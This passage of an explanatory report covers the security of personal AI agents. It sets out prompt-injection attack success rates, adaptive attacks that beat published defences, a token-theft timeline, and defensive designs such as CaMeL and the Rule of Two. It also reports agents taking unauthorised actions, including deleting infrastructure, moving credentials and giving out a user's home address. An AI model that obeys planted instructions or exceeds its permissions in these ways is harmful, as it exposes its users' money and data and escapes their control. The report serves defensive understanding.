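OpenClaw keeps much of its memory in text files that the user can open. MEMORY.md holds long-term memories, and the "memory" folder holds dated notes. Other files, including AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and USER.md, describe how the agent should behave and what it knows about its owner. HEARTBEAT.md usually contains the instructions for background work. A false entry in one of the core files is especially serious because the software can load it in every session. Some installations also keep memories in a database, which is harder to read, so discarding it may be safer than searching it for one false sentence.

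A self-run agent that can use the command line could have installed anything on its computer. An experienced user might find the malware but could not easily be sure of having found all of it, so the advice in the table is to erase the computer, which may take a whole weekend. Someone who kept the agent on a separate machine will lose much less by erasing it.

### Changing the password but not the token

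Suppose a thief has copied a refresh token for a mailbox of 20,000 messages. The thief can use it to obtain new access tokens, which each last an hour and allow the thief to read, send and delete mail and change the mail settings. The mail service does not cancel refresh tokens when the user changes the password. The thief's program copies ten messages a second and renews its access token every hour.

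| Time | What happens | What the thief has |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The thief starts copying mail | Full use of the mailbox |
| Monday 09:25 | The user notices a strange sent message and changes the password | Full use of the mailbox and 15,000 copied messages |
| Monday 09:34 | The program finishes copying the old mail | Full use of the mailbox and all 20,000 messages |
| Monday 14:00 | The thief resets the password of the user's shopping account, then deletes the reset email | The shopping account as well |
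| Monday 20:00 | The thief adds a rule that forwards new mail to another address | A copy of all new mail |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The thief obtains one more access token | Full use of the mailbox for up to another hour |
| Tuesday 09:25 | The user revokes the refresh token | No way to get new access tokens, but the current one may still work |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The last access token expires | The copied mail, the shopping account and the forwarding rule |

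If the user had revoked the token when changing the password, the thief would have lost access to the mailbox by 10:00 on Monday, before they could take the shopping account or add the forwarding rule. Most of the old mail would still have been lost. Revoking the token at 09:25 could have saved at most 5,000 messages, and only if the service had rejected the existing access token immediately.

On Tuesday morning the thief still receives every new email, and will until the user finds and deletes the forwarding rule. The user may think the attack is over, because the password is new and the token no longer works. The user also has to recover the shopping account separately, because changes at the mail service don't affect the password the thief set for that account.

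## How often do attacks on agents succeed?

Unlike a stolen token, planted text works only some of the time. Researchers measure this with an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches their goal. Anthropic published rates of both 0% and 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

### What the number depends on

The system card for Opus 4.6, in which its developer describes tests of the model, gives attack success rates for two settings. According to the news site VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to hijack the model failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen and could reason at length before acting, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

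The success rate also depends on what researchers count as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. But after seeing how the agent responded, participants asked for a verdict on only about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

A useless agent can also have a low attack success rate, since one that refused to open any email would have a perfect score. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags. PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, a rival defence, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of its users' real tasks.

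Success also depends on the attacker's effort. Ready-made attacks worked against agents trained with PIPETTE in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected model.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a fixed set of tests that lets researchers compare agents under the same conditions. It simulates four settings: an office with email and a calendar, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

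The targeted attack success rate is the share of these cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Ordinary code checks the result, for example by looking for a transfer in the simulated bank. The researchers did not use an AI model as the judge because planted text that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model the paper studied most closely, carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the planted text correctly named the user and the model. The rate fell to about 23% when the text got either name wrong, so a fraudster who knows both names has an advantage over one who guesses. The paper's introduction gives a rate below 25% for the best agents, but that figure may be left over from an earlier version.

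The task made an even bigger difference. Attacks worked in 92% of the Slack cases, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. The attacks never achieved one goal in the travel agency cases, because it required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one.

These results are for models from 2024, but researchers still use the test. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it. But old attacks may no longer reveal much about new models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further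 progress.

### Public competitions

In competitions, people devise attacks for prize money instead of using a fixed set. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the testing company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, for a total of $171,800 in prizes. In about 1.8 million attempts, they got an agent to break its rules more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly.

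That is about 3.4% of attempts. The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides the successes by the number of user sessions, and a session can contain several messages.

Participants in the competition could also play a user trying to make the agent misbehave, which has little to do with hijacking. These direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Attacks that hid instructions in data the agent read, the main concern for someone with a personal agent, succeeded in 27.1%. When the hidden instructions were meant to trigger a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised transaction, they succeeded in 36.8%.

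The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks from the competition and tried them on 19 models. A single try caused violations in 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models. Participants had already shown that these attacks worked, so the result is better evidence of how easily criminals could reuse a good attack than of how often a new one would succeed.

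In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These lower rates are not evidence of a large improvement on the earlier 27.1%, because the two competitions counted attempts differently and the later one usually counted an attack only if it stayed hidden from the user. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to one-shot attacks, and caution that the results do not show how often attacks happen in the real world.

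Skill varies widely between attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded even once. The contest covered many kinds of harmful behaviour, so the 2.8% is not a success rate for prompt injection.

### Attackers who adapt

A developer can make a defence look strong by testing it only against attacks that existed before it did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied 12 published defences and designed attacks for each. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

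The 12 defences were of four kinds. Some added instructions that marked outside text or repeated the user's request, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some used separate detectors, and the rest relied on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. A few were designed to stop users from getting round a model's rules, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

On AgentDojo, attack success rates against two defences that used added instructions rose from as low as 1% of test cases to more than 95%. Against a defence that used training, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant detector still let through 71% of attacks. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios, the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together broke every scenario.

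Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and let them see a detector's confidence score after each try. Few criminals would have that advantage. The researchers still recommend using detectors, which are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks, as part of a defence. None of the 12 defences was a fixed limit on what an agent can do, such as a block on payments, so the results don't apply to such limits.

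A test that a company commissions can also understate how often a targeted attack would succeed. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm recorded a 0.00% attack success rate for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, over 72 scenarios run ten times each, but that a researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

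Testing an agent against thousands of attacks doesn't make it secure if most of them are alike. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection and then attacked both models in new ways. In the worst case, they hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other model in 11. They think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. Forty tasks is a small test, but they saw the same pattern in three of four set-ups.

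### The newest models

The best comparison between companies uses a Gray Swan test of prompt injection that measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results for several companies' models, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Who reported it |
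|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Self-reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | Self-reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | Self-reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | Self-reported |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Anthropic, a competitor |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | Anthropic, a competitor |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | Anthropic, a competitor |

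The table shows July figures for models, not finished products. Meta and OpenAI add safeguards around the models in their personal agents, so attacks on Muse or a dot might succeed less often than the table shows.

Gray Swan published its own results in December, and this time Google's models did best. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan now uses version 2.0 of its test, so these results may not be comparable with July's.

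The range matters most to people who run their own agents, because they choose the model. Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it at home. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, so someone who picks one for privacy or to save money may be giving up a good deal of protection. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also develops tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still came last.

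Another company's test might rank the models differently. The security firm PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one in which attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate against that model contradicts this, unless PromptArmor wrote the claim before those results came out. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that leading models are vulnerable.

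Browser agents have their own tests. In figures Anthropic published in May for Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. By July, Anthropic was reporting an attack success rate of 0% for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

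Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, using the usual 95% limit and assuming the scenarios were a random sample of independent cases. Anthropic also chose the scenarios itself, and a criminal may think of attacks that the test did not include.

OpenAI reports a robustness score, where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's own October score for planted instructions, which would mean that about 2.9% of the test attacks worked. This score is not safely comparable with Anthropic's numbers. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, and a test with new attacks would be harder.

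### What repeated attempts add up to

Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate for attacks that adapt and combine several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Even a low rate matters because an attacker who can email an agent can usually do so many times.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and no attempt affects any other, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is about 10% with 10 attempts and about 95% with 300.

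Real attempts affect each other, or at least share a cause. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which can be compared with the same calculation.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The calculated figure is close for 10 attempts but far too high for 100. A likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so early attempts succeed on the easy ones and later attempts mostly fail again on the hard ones. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the rest. The average success rate would be 1%, but 100 attempts at any of the other 99 tasks would all fail.

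Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can see how the agent responds and use that to improve the next attempt. This is why the rewritten attacks on PIPETTE did better than the ready-made ones. Someone who emails a stranger's agent often gets no response to learn from, but could first practise on their own copy of the same product.

A mass fraudster spreads attempts over many victims. If a planted instruction has a 1% chance of working and reaches 100,000 agents, the fraudster can expect about 1,000 successes. But many of those agents will be the same product running the same model, so the instruction may fail against nearly all of them or work against a large share. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked for 21 of their 41 target behaviours and across several model families. Once a provider recognises an attack, it can block the message for all its customers.

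### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these rates measures a particular user's chance of being attacked this year. That chance depends on how many criminals try, and there is much less evidence about that number.

Google's search of the public web, published in April 2026, is the best attempt so far to see what instructions people are planting for AI agents. Google's researchers scanned several of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, each of which contains two to three billion pages. They found only a small number of instructions meant to steal data. These were simple, and one was plainly the website owner's own experiment. The researchers did not see many of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using them at scale.

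The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could amount to only a few more instructions. The archive also leaves out most social media, where others have found planted instructions. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker who takes control of them and because criminals can use their own agents to cut costs.

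Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a site's owner, its contributors and outside attackers can all put instructions in a page. A well-run website can therefore contain planted instructions that its owner doesn't know about, for instance in a comment or a review.

Underhill reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. This suggests interest, but it doesn't show how many people have used the tools or with what result. The infostealer that copied a victim's OpenClaw files is better evidence of real crime, but there is no report that it led to a loss. The theft from Freysa did cause a loss, though Freysa was not a consumer's agent.

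None of this shows how many consumers have lost money because someone hijacked their agent, or how much they have lost. The low number of known cases is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. Meta, OpenAI and Google opened their personal agents to the public only recently, and a hijacked agent can hide its actions. A victim who notices a strange payment will probably report it to the bank as ordinary card fraud, without knowing that the agent was involved.

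## What can providers build in to limit the damage?

Providers have to choose their defences without knowing how often criminals hijack personal agents, but they can work out in advance what each defence would still do after a hijacking. In February 2025, OpenAI's *deep research system card* distinguished defences that make a hijacking less likely from those that limit the damage afterwards. It covers deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI trained the model on new examples so that planted instructions would work less often. It also restricted the surrounding software to make a leak less likely even after an attack had fooled the model.

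A well-trained model will probably refuse to forward its user's mail to a stranger, but an agent with no permission to send mail cannot forward it, whatever the model has read. Removing that permission gives much stronger assurance, but it prevents only one kind of harm and also stops the user from sending mail through the agent.

### Training and detectors

Developers train a model on conversations in which an email or web page contains a planted instruction. They reward it for continuing the user's task and penalise it for obeying the planted instruction. The model learns to ignore many planted instructions it never saw in training, but nobody can list the wordings that would still work.

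Its resistance also depends on how the text arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model rarely failed when attackers addressed it directly, but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol's robustness scores in OpenAI's tests were 1.000 for connectors and 0.910 for function calling, which is how developers usually give a model their own tools. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 9% of the function-calling attacks worked. The lower score matters more to people who run their own agents, because such software generally relies on function calling. Neither score applies to Dots, which use newer GPT-6 models.

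A detector is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that looks for attacks in what the agent reads or in what it is about to do. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than real ones. If a mailbox receives 10,000 emails a year, two of them attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine emails would probably catch both attacks, but it would also flag about 100 genuine emails. A provider can make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but more attacks will then get through.

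Training and detectors seldom interrupt the user, and they can stop some attacks that restrictions cannot. For instance, an agent needs no permission to give its user a false summary of an email. But attackers who adapt to a particular defence of this kind have usually beaten it, so providers can't rely on these defences alone.

### Restricted permissions and isolation

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires, and isolation means running it where it cannot reach anything else. Both also limit damage when there is no attacker. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions its users had not authorised more often than the earlier GPT-5.5 did, and that these included deleting infrastructure and moving credentials. Withholding the necessary permissions would prevent such actions, whether they resulted from an attack or from the model exceeding its instructions.

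*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company restricts its coding agent, Codex, internally. A sandbox determines where Codex can write files and whether it can use the network. A separate approval policy determines when Codex has to ask before doing something, such as working outside the sandbox. Codex can connect to websites that the company expects it to need, but it needs approval for unfamiliar ones and cannot connect to those on a blocked list. Administrators can set requirements that employees cannot override.

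A restriction like this can still be too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing email, which a hijacked agent could use to send private data in a plausible message. The same weakness let data out of Superhuman through a permitted Google address. To stop such a message without blocking all email, the software needs to track where the message's contents and recipient address came from.

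### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that keeps track of this. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", after the capabilities that Hardy preferred to access lists. CaMeL surrounds an existing model with ordinary software, so developers don't have to retrain it.

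In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It does not see the meeting notes or any other outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
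2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the notes but does not show them to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to another model, which extracts the address and the document's name. This reading model has no tools. If planted text tells it to delete the user's files, it has no means of doing so. It can only return an answer in the format that the program requires.
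4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's address gets a label showing that it came from the meeting notes. Anything the program calculates from the address keeps that label.
5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow the assistant to send a document only to an address the user typed or to someone who already has access to the document. If the address fails the check, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

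In 2023, Willison proposed separating the two models, but Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues point out that separation alone is not enough. An attacker who can edit the meeting notes could replace Bob's address with their own. The program would still run as planned, but it would send the document to the attacker. The labels and the policy are meant to catch this.

Google's Gemini also had separate agents, but its calendar agent passed the planted invitation title to the main model. CaMeL's planning model would never receive the title.

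### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it costs

In CaMeL, a planning model writes the agent's program without seeing the text that the agent will read. However that text is worded, it cannot add a step to the program or choose a tool that the program does not already use. This is the closest equivalent that agents have to the parameterised queries that protect databases.

The guarantee is weaker here than for a database query, where a strange name does little harm, because a strange address in a program that sends email can send a document to a thief. The policy has to deal with that address, so the protection is only as good as the policy. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only when a message is urgent, planted text can also influence which branch it takes. The guarantee also depends on an honest request from the user and an interpreter without serious bugs.

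*Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of Python because it is hard to prove in advance where a Python program will send data. The type of a value can change as the program runs, and an error can send the program down an unexpected path. The paper recommends a small language designed for security, with simple conditions and a limit on how many times a step can repeat.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to the revised version of Debenedetti and Shumailov's paper. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes an agent slower and more expensive to run.

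The loss falls heavily on tasks that the user's request does not spell out. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to do the jobs listed in a colleague's email. CaMeL's planning model cannot plan those jobs because it cannot read the email. People want personal agents to do this kind of work, and some products go further. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promotes dots as assistants that find ways to help before the user asks. Without a request from the user, CaMeL has nothing trustworthy to plan from. A provider could let the user approve a standing list of jobs, such as checking bills for price rises, but the agent would then be less able to notice anything unexpected.

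Someone also has to write policies for each connected service, because a policy that suits a calendar may be useless for a pharmacy. If the policies are too strict, the user will receive constant requests for approval.

CaMeL also leaves some attacks untouched:

- Planted text can make the reading model give a false summary of an email, or recommend a particular hotel. The program still runs as planned, but the user gets bad information.
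- Some programs leak information through their visible behaviour. If a program loads a web page once for every unpaid bill, the page's owner can count the visits.
- A thief with a stolen access token can go directly to the mail service and avoid CaMeL altogether.

### The Rule of Two and its use in products

Meta's Rule of Two is much simpler to implement. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to act. A developer can check whether an agent complies from a list of its permissions, without building an interpreter or labelling any data.

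Meta's rule is simple but restrictive. A mail assistant that can read private messages from strangers already has two of the properties, so under the rule it can't send anything without supervision. CaMeL allows an agent to have all three, as long as each action complies with the policy. The policy might let the assistant answer known contacts on its own and stop only messages that would send private data to a new address.

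Commercial agents in 2026 mostly use the simpler approach. Dots, for example, do some research in the background without a task from the user. OpenAI, quoted by Engadget, describes the tools for this work as read-only, so they cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the user's browser or computer. The protection would weaken if the research results carried planted text into the dot's ordinary sessions. A dot that had read a poisoned email overnight could then act on it the next morning, when it again had permission to act. CaMeL's labels could prevent this if the provider kept them attached to everything the agent remembered.

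Another way to satisfy the rule is to have a person supervise the agent's changes. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes this as the default for a separate business product, where actions that write to another service need human approval unless the agent's builder changes the setting.

### How OpenAI says it protects dots

Dots combine several of these defences. Most public information about Dots comes from OpenAI, so the following account relies largely on the company's claims.

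Each dot has its own cloud computer, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* describes as separate from the user's device unless the user connects the two. Malware that a dot downloads should therefore stay off the user's device. But the separate computer doesn't protect the user's mailbox, because the dot can reach it through a connector wherever it runs.

With the user's approval, software can fill in a saved login so that a ChatGPT dot can sign in to a website. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) takes its details from OpenAI's help pages and did not test them. For logins saved in the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says that the user checks the website's address before approving and that the model never sees the password. This protection does not cover a password that the user pastes into the conversation.

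Once the dot signs in to a website, it stays signed in until the website ends the session or the user clears the cookies in the dot's cloud browser. The user approves the sign-in but not each later visit, so a hijacked dot could use the account at any point during the session. OpenAI also lets users require the dot to ask before it opens each new website, and advises against the setting that always allows new websites.

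OpenAI gives dots built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying the user must take over for the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money". If the software enforces this rule rather than leaving it to the model, it is a stronger protection than a request for approval, because planted text can't make the dot complete the action. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says the owner can pause the dot at any time.

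ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, for each purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). The shop receives a payment token instead of the card number. Neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card details, so neither can leak them. However, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with payment methods the user has saved on shops' own websites. These purchases do not go through Wallet and may not have the same check.

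OpenAI also announced in December that dots were less likely to ask again for permission the user had already given. This means fewer interruptions, but it also makes the scope of the original permission more important. Approving one message to a plumber should not cover every later message to the same address.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among the protections. OpenAI describes such a check in Codex, which sends its planned action and the recent context to another AI agent for review. The reviewer can automatically approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has given enough authority for it. Otherwise a person has to decide. The check for dots may work differently.

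Suppose planted text fools an agent in 2% of attempts and its reviewer in 10%. If these failures were independent, only 0.2% of attempts would fool both. But the reviewer may be a similar model reading some of the same text, so wording that fools one could well fool the other. A reviewer that sees only the user's request and the proposed action would be harder to influence, though it might lack the context to judge an unusual request.

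TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that the safeguards can also pause or stop a dot's work when they detect malicious instructions or behaviour. OpenAI accepts that its defences against planted text "do not eliminate" the risk, according to Xcelcor.

OpenAI has published a system card about its own tests of dots, but there is little independent evidence. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass and a Claude Dispatch Flaw* (2026) has the closest outside result, though for a different protection. It reports that the security company Check Point bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. That is a good reason for outsiders to test the protections for dots, although it doesn't show whether they would fail.

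### Muse's similar design

Meta's published design for Muse resembles OpenAI's design for dots. It gives each user a separate cloud computer and runs a security check on purchases. Muse's Sentinel tool monitors whatever leaves that computer, so it could catch a leak even if the model failed to detect the attack.

A provider's software should keep a record of where text came from, because a malicious page cannot change that record even if its text looks like a trusted message. The web page that got past Muse's safeguards did so by imitating Muse's browsing tool.

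Muse's permissions have also caused trouble without an attacker. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to sell some things on Facebook Marketplace, and it gave his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time" for a message that contained his address, though he first thought Muse had acted without permission.

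A narrower permission could have prevented this. Muse could have let Robb approve all replies about the price at once, but asked him again before giving his address to each new buyer. The software would have had to recognise the address as private and record which buyers he had allowed to see it, much as CaMeL does with its labels.

Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, found that Muse could read his text messages after he installed its Mac app. He believed he had refused this permission. A Meta executive replied that users have to turn on message syncing themselves. Whoever is right, Muse's separate cloud computer could not keep the messages private once the Mac app had copied them there.

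### OpenClaw 2.0's defaults

OpenClaw offers some of the same protections, but its users have to set them up. The Register reported in August 2026 that version 2.0 left its sandbox off by default and stored secrets unencrypted. ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026) describes the same release as a response to security researchers' concerns that improved isolation and the handling of secrets. Both accounts can be true, because a project can improve its sandbox and still leave it off by default.

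Bangkila's *OpenClaw 2.0* recounts that the release's developers set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, rather than to strengthen security, and that the work spread through the rest of the program over seven weeks. An easier installer brings in people with less technical knowledge, who are also the least likely to change a default.

Users could turn on the sandbox by changing a couple of lines in a settings file, according to a guide the sign-in company Auth0 wrote before version 2.0. But the sandbox also makes OpenClaw less useful. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists passwords, API keys, browser cookies and the computer's files among the things OpenClaw needs to work as intended. With the sandbox on, someone who wants the agent to organise a photo collection has to give it access to that folder. The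 developers could ask users during installation what the agent needs access to, and leave everything else closed.

Encrypting the secrets is harder for an agent that works unattended, because it must decrypt them without its owner. If the key is stored in a nearby folder, a thief can copy both the key and the secrets. OpenAI sets up Codex for its own staff to keep credentials in the operating system's keyring, a protected store that usually opens when the user signs in to the computer. If OpenClaw did the same, an infostealer that only copied its folder, as one did in February, would get no usable credentials from it. More capable malware running under the user's account might still request them from the keyring.

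Someone who connects OpenClaw to an OpenAI model gets the model's training but not all the safeguards OpenAI puts around its own products. NeuralTrust argues that OpenAI's case for the safety of GPT-5.6 depends increasingly on controls that run on OpenAI's servers, so people who build agents elsewhere have to recreate them. NeuralTrust sells security for AI systems, which gives it a reason to stress this gap, but OpenAI's practice supports the point. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists sandboxing, automatic review, a separate identity for each agent and monitoring among the protections OpenAI uses for such agents, and a person at home is unlikely to build all of these.

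### Paying an invoice under three designs

A user asks an agent to pay a $240 invoice that a plumber emailed. The user has paid this plumber before, so the bank has the plumber's account saved as a payee.

In one design, the provider relies on a trained model and a detector, and the agent can read mail, send mail and make bank transfers by itself. In another, which resembles dots, the agent prepares everything, but the user must approve outgoing messages and make any bank transfers. A third design uses CaMeL with a policy that allows payments of up to $500 to saved payees and requires approval for all other payments.

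| | Trained model and detector | User approves messages and makes transfers | CaMeL with a payment policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text requests the user's bank statements | The model will probably ignore it, but may send them | The user can refuse to send the message | The program has no step that sends mail |
| Hidden text tells the agent to pay a thief's account | The model will probably ignore it, but may pay | The user can notice the wrong account | The policy stops the payment and the user has to decide |
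| A false invoice gives a thief's account number, with no hidden text | The agent may well pay, because the invoice looks normal | The user has to notice that the number has changed | The policy stops the payment and the user has to decide |
| Hidden text raises the amount to $480 | The agent may pay too much | The user can notice the wrong amount | The agent may pay too much, but only to the plumber |
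| Cost to the user | Very little, since the agent can pay while the user is away | The user has to be present for every payment | The user has to approve new payees, and some unusual requests fail |

The false invoice is the hardest case for a trained model because nothing in it looks like an attack. Some genuine invoices also have a changed account number. Training the model to treat every change as suspicious would help only if the model could check the number with the plumber through another channel.

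CaMeL handles this better because the planning model can write a program that takes only the amount from the email and gets the account number from the bank's list of saved payees. A thief who controls the email can change how much the plumber receives, up to the policy's limit, but cannot redirect the money. The user could probably get an overpayment back from the plumber, which is far easier than recovering money from a thief.

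This advantage disappears when the user has never paid the plumber before. The account number then has to come from the invoice or the user, and CaMeL can only stop and ask. Its interpreter can show that the number came from an email, but not whether it belongs to the plumber. If the user approves the thief's number, the payment goes through.

CaMeL would also have trouble if the plumber wrote, "Pay half now, and the rest once you've checked the boiler." The planning model writes the program before the system reads the message, so the program would not provide for two payments. An agent that prepares the work for a person to approve could read the message, suggest a payment of $120 and set a reminder for the rest.

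A provider could combine the designs so that the agent automatically pays saved payees up to a limit and asks the user to approve any other payment. Someone with regular bills might then see only a few requests a year, mostly about new account numbers. Each request could advise the user to call the payee on a phone number that did not come from the invoice.

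## How much of the security work can users do?

Advice to phone the plumber helps only if the user makes the call. Providers can't make users read a request for approval, however clearly it is written. They also don't know enough about a user's life to make every decision themselves.

### What users can decide and what they can't judge

Some decisions depend on what the user wants, so nobody else can make them well:

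- Which accounts to connect, and whether the agent may act in them or only read.
- How much the agent may spend without asking.
- Who may receive private details, such as a home address.
- Which actions the agent may repeat without asking again.
- When to withdraw access.

People who run OpenClaw themselves also choose which computer it runs on, when to install updates and whether strangers can reach its control panel from the internet.

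Other questions matter just as much, but the user has no practical way to answer them:

- Whether the model resists planted instructions, since even its developer's results vary widely between tests.
- Whether a skill contains a mistake that leaks credentials.
- Whether a connector has gained new functions since the user approved it.
- How well the provider protects the tokens it stores.
- Whether the agent's account of its own actions is true.

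Even a simple spending limit requires some trust. The user can set a limit of $50, but usually can't check whether the software enforces it or only passes it to the model as an instruction.

### What OpenClaw users recommend

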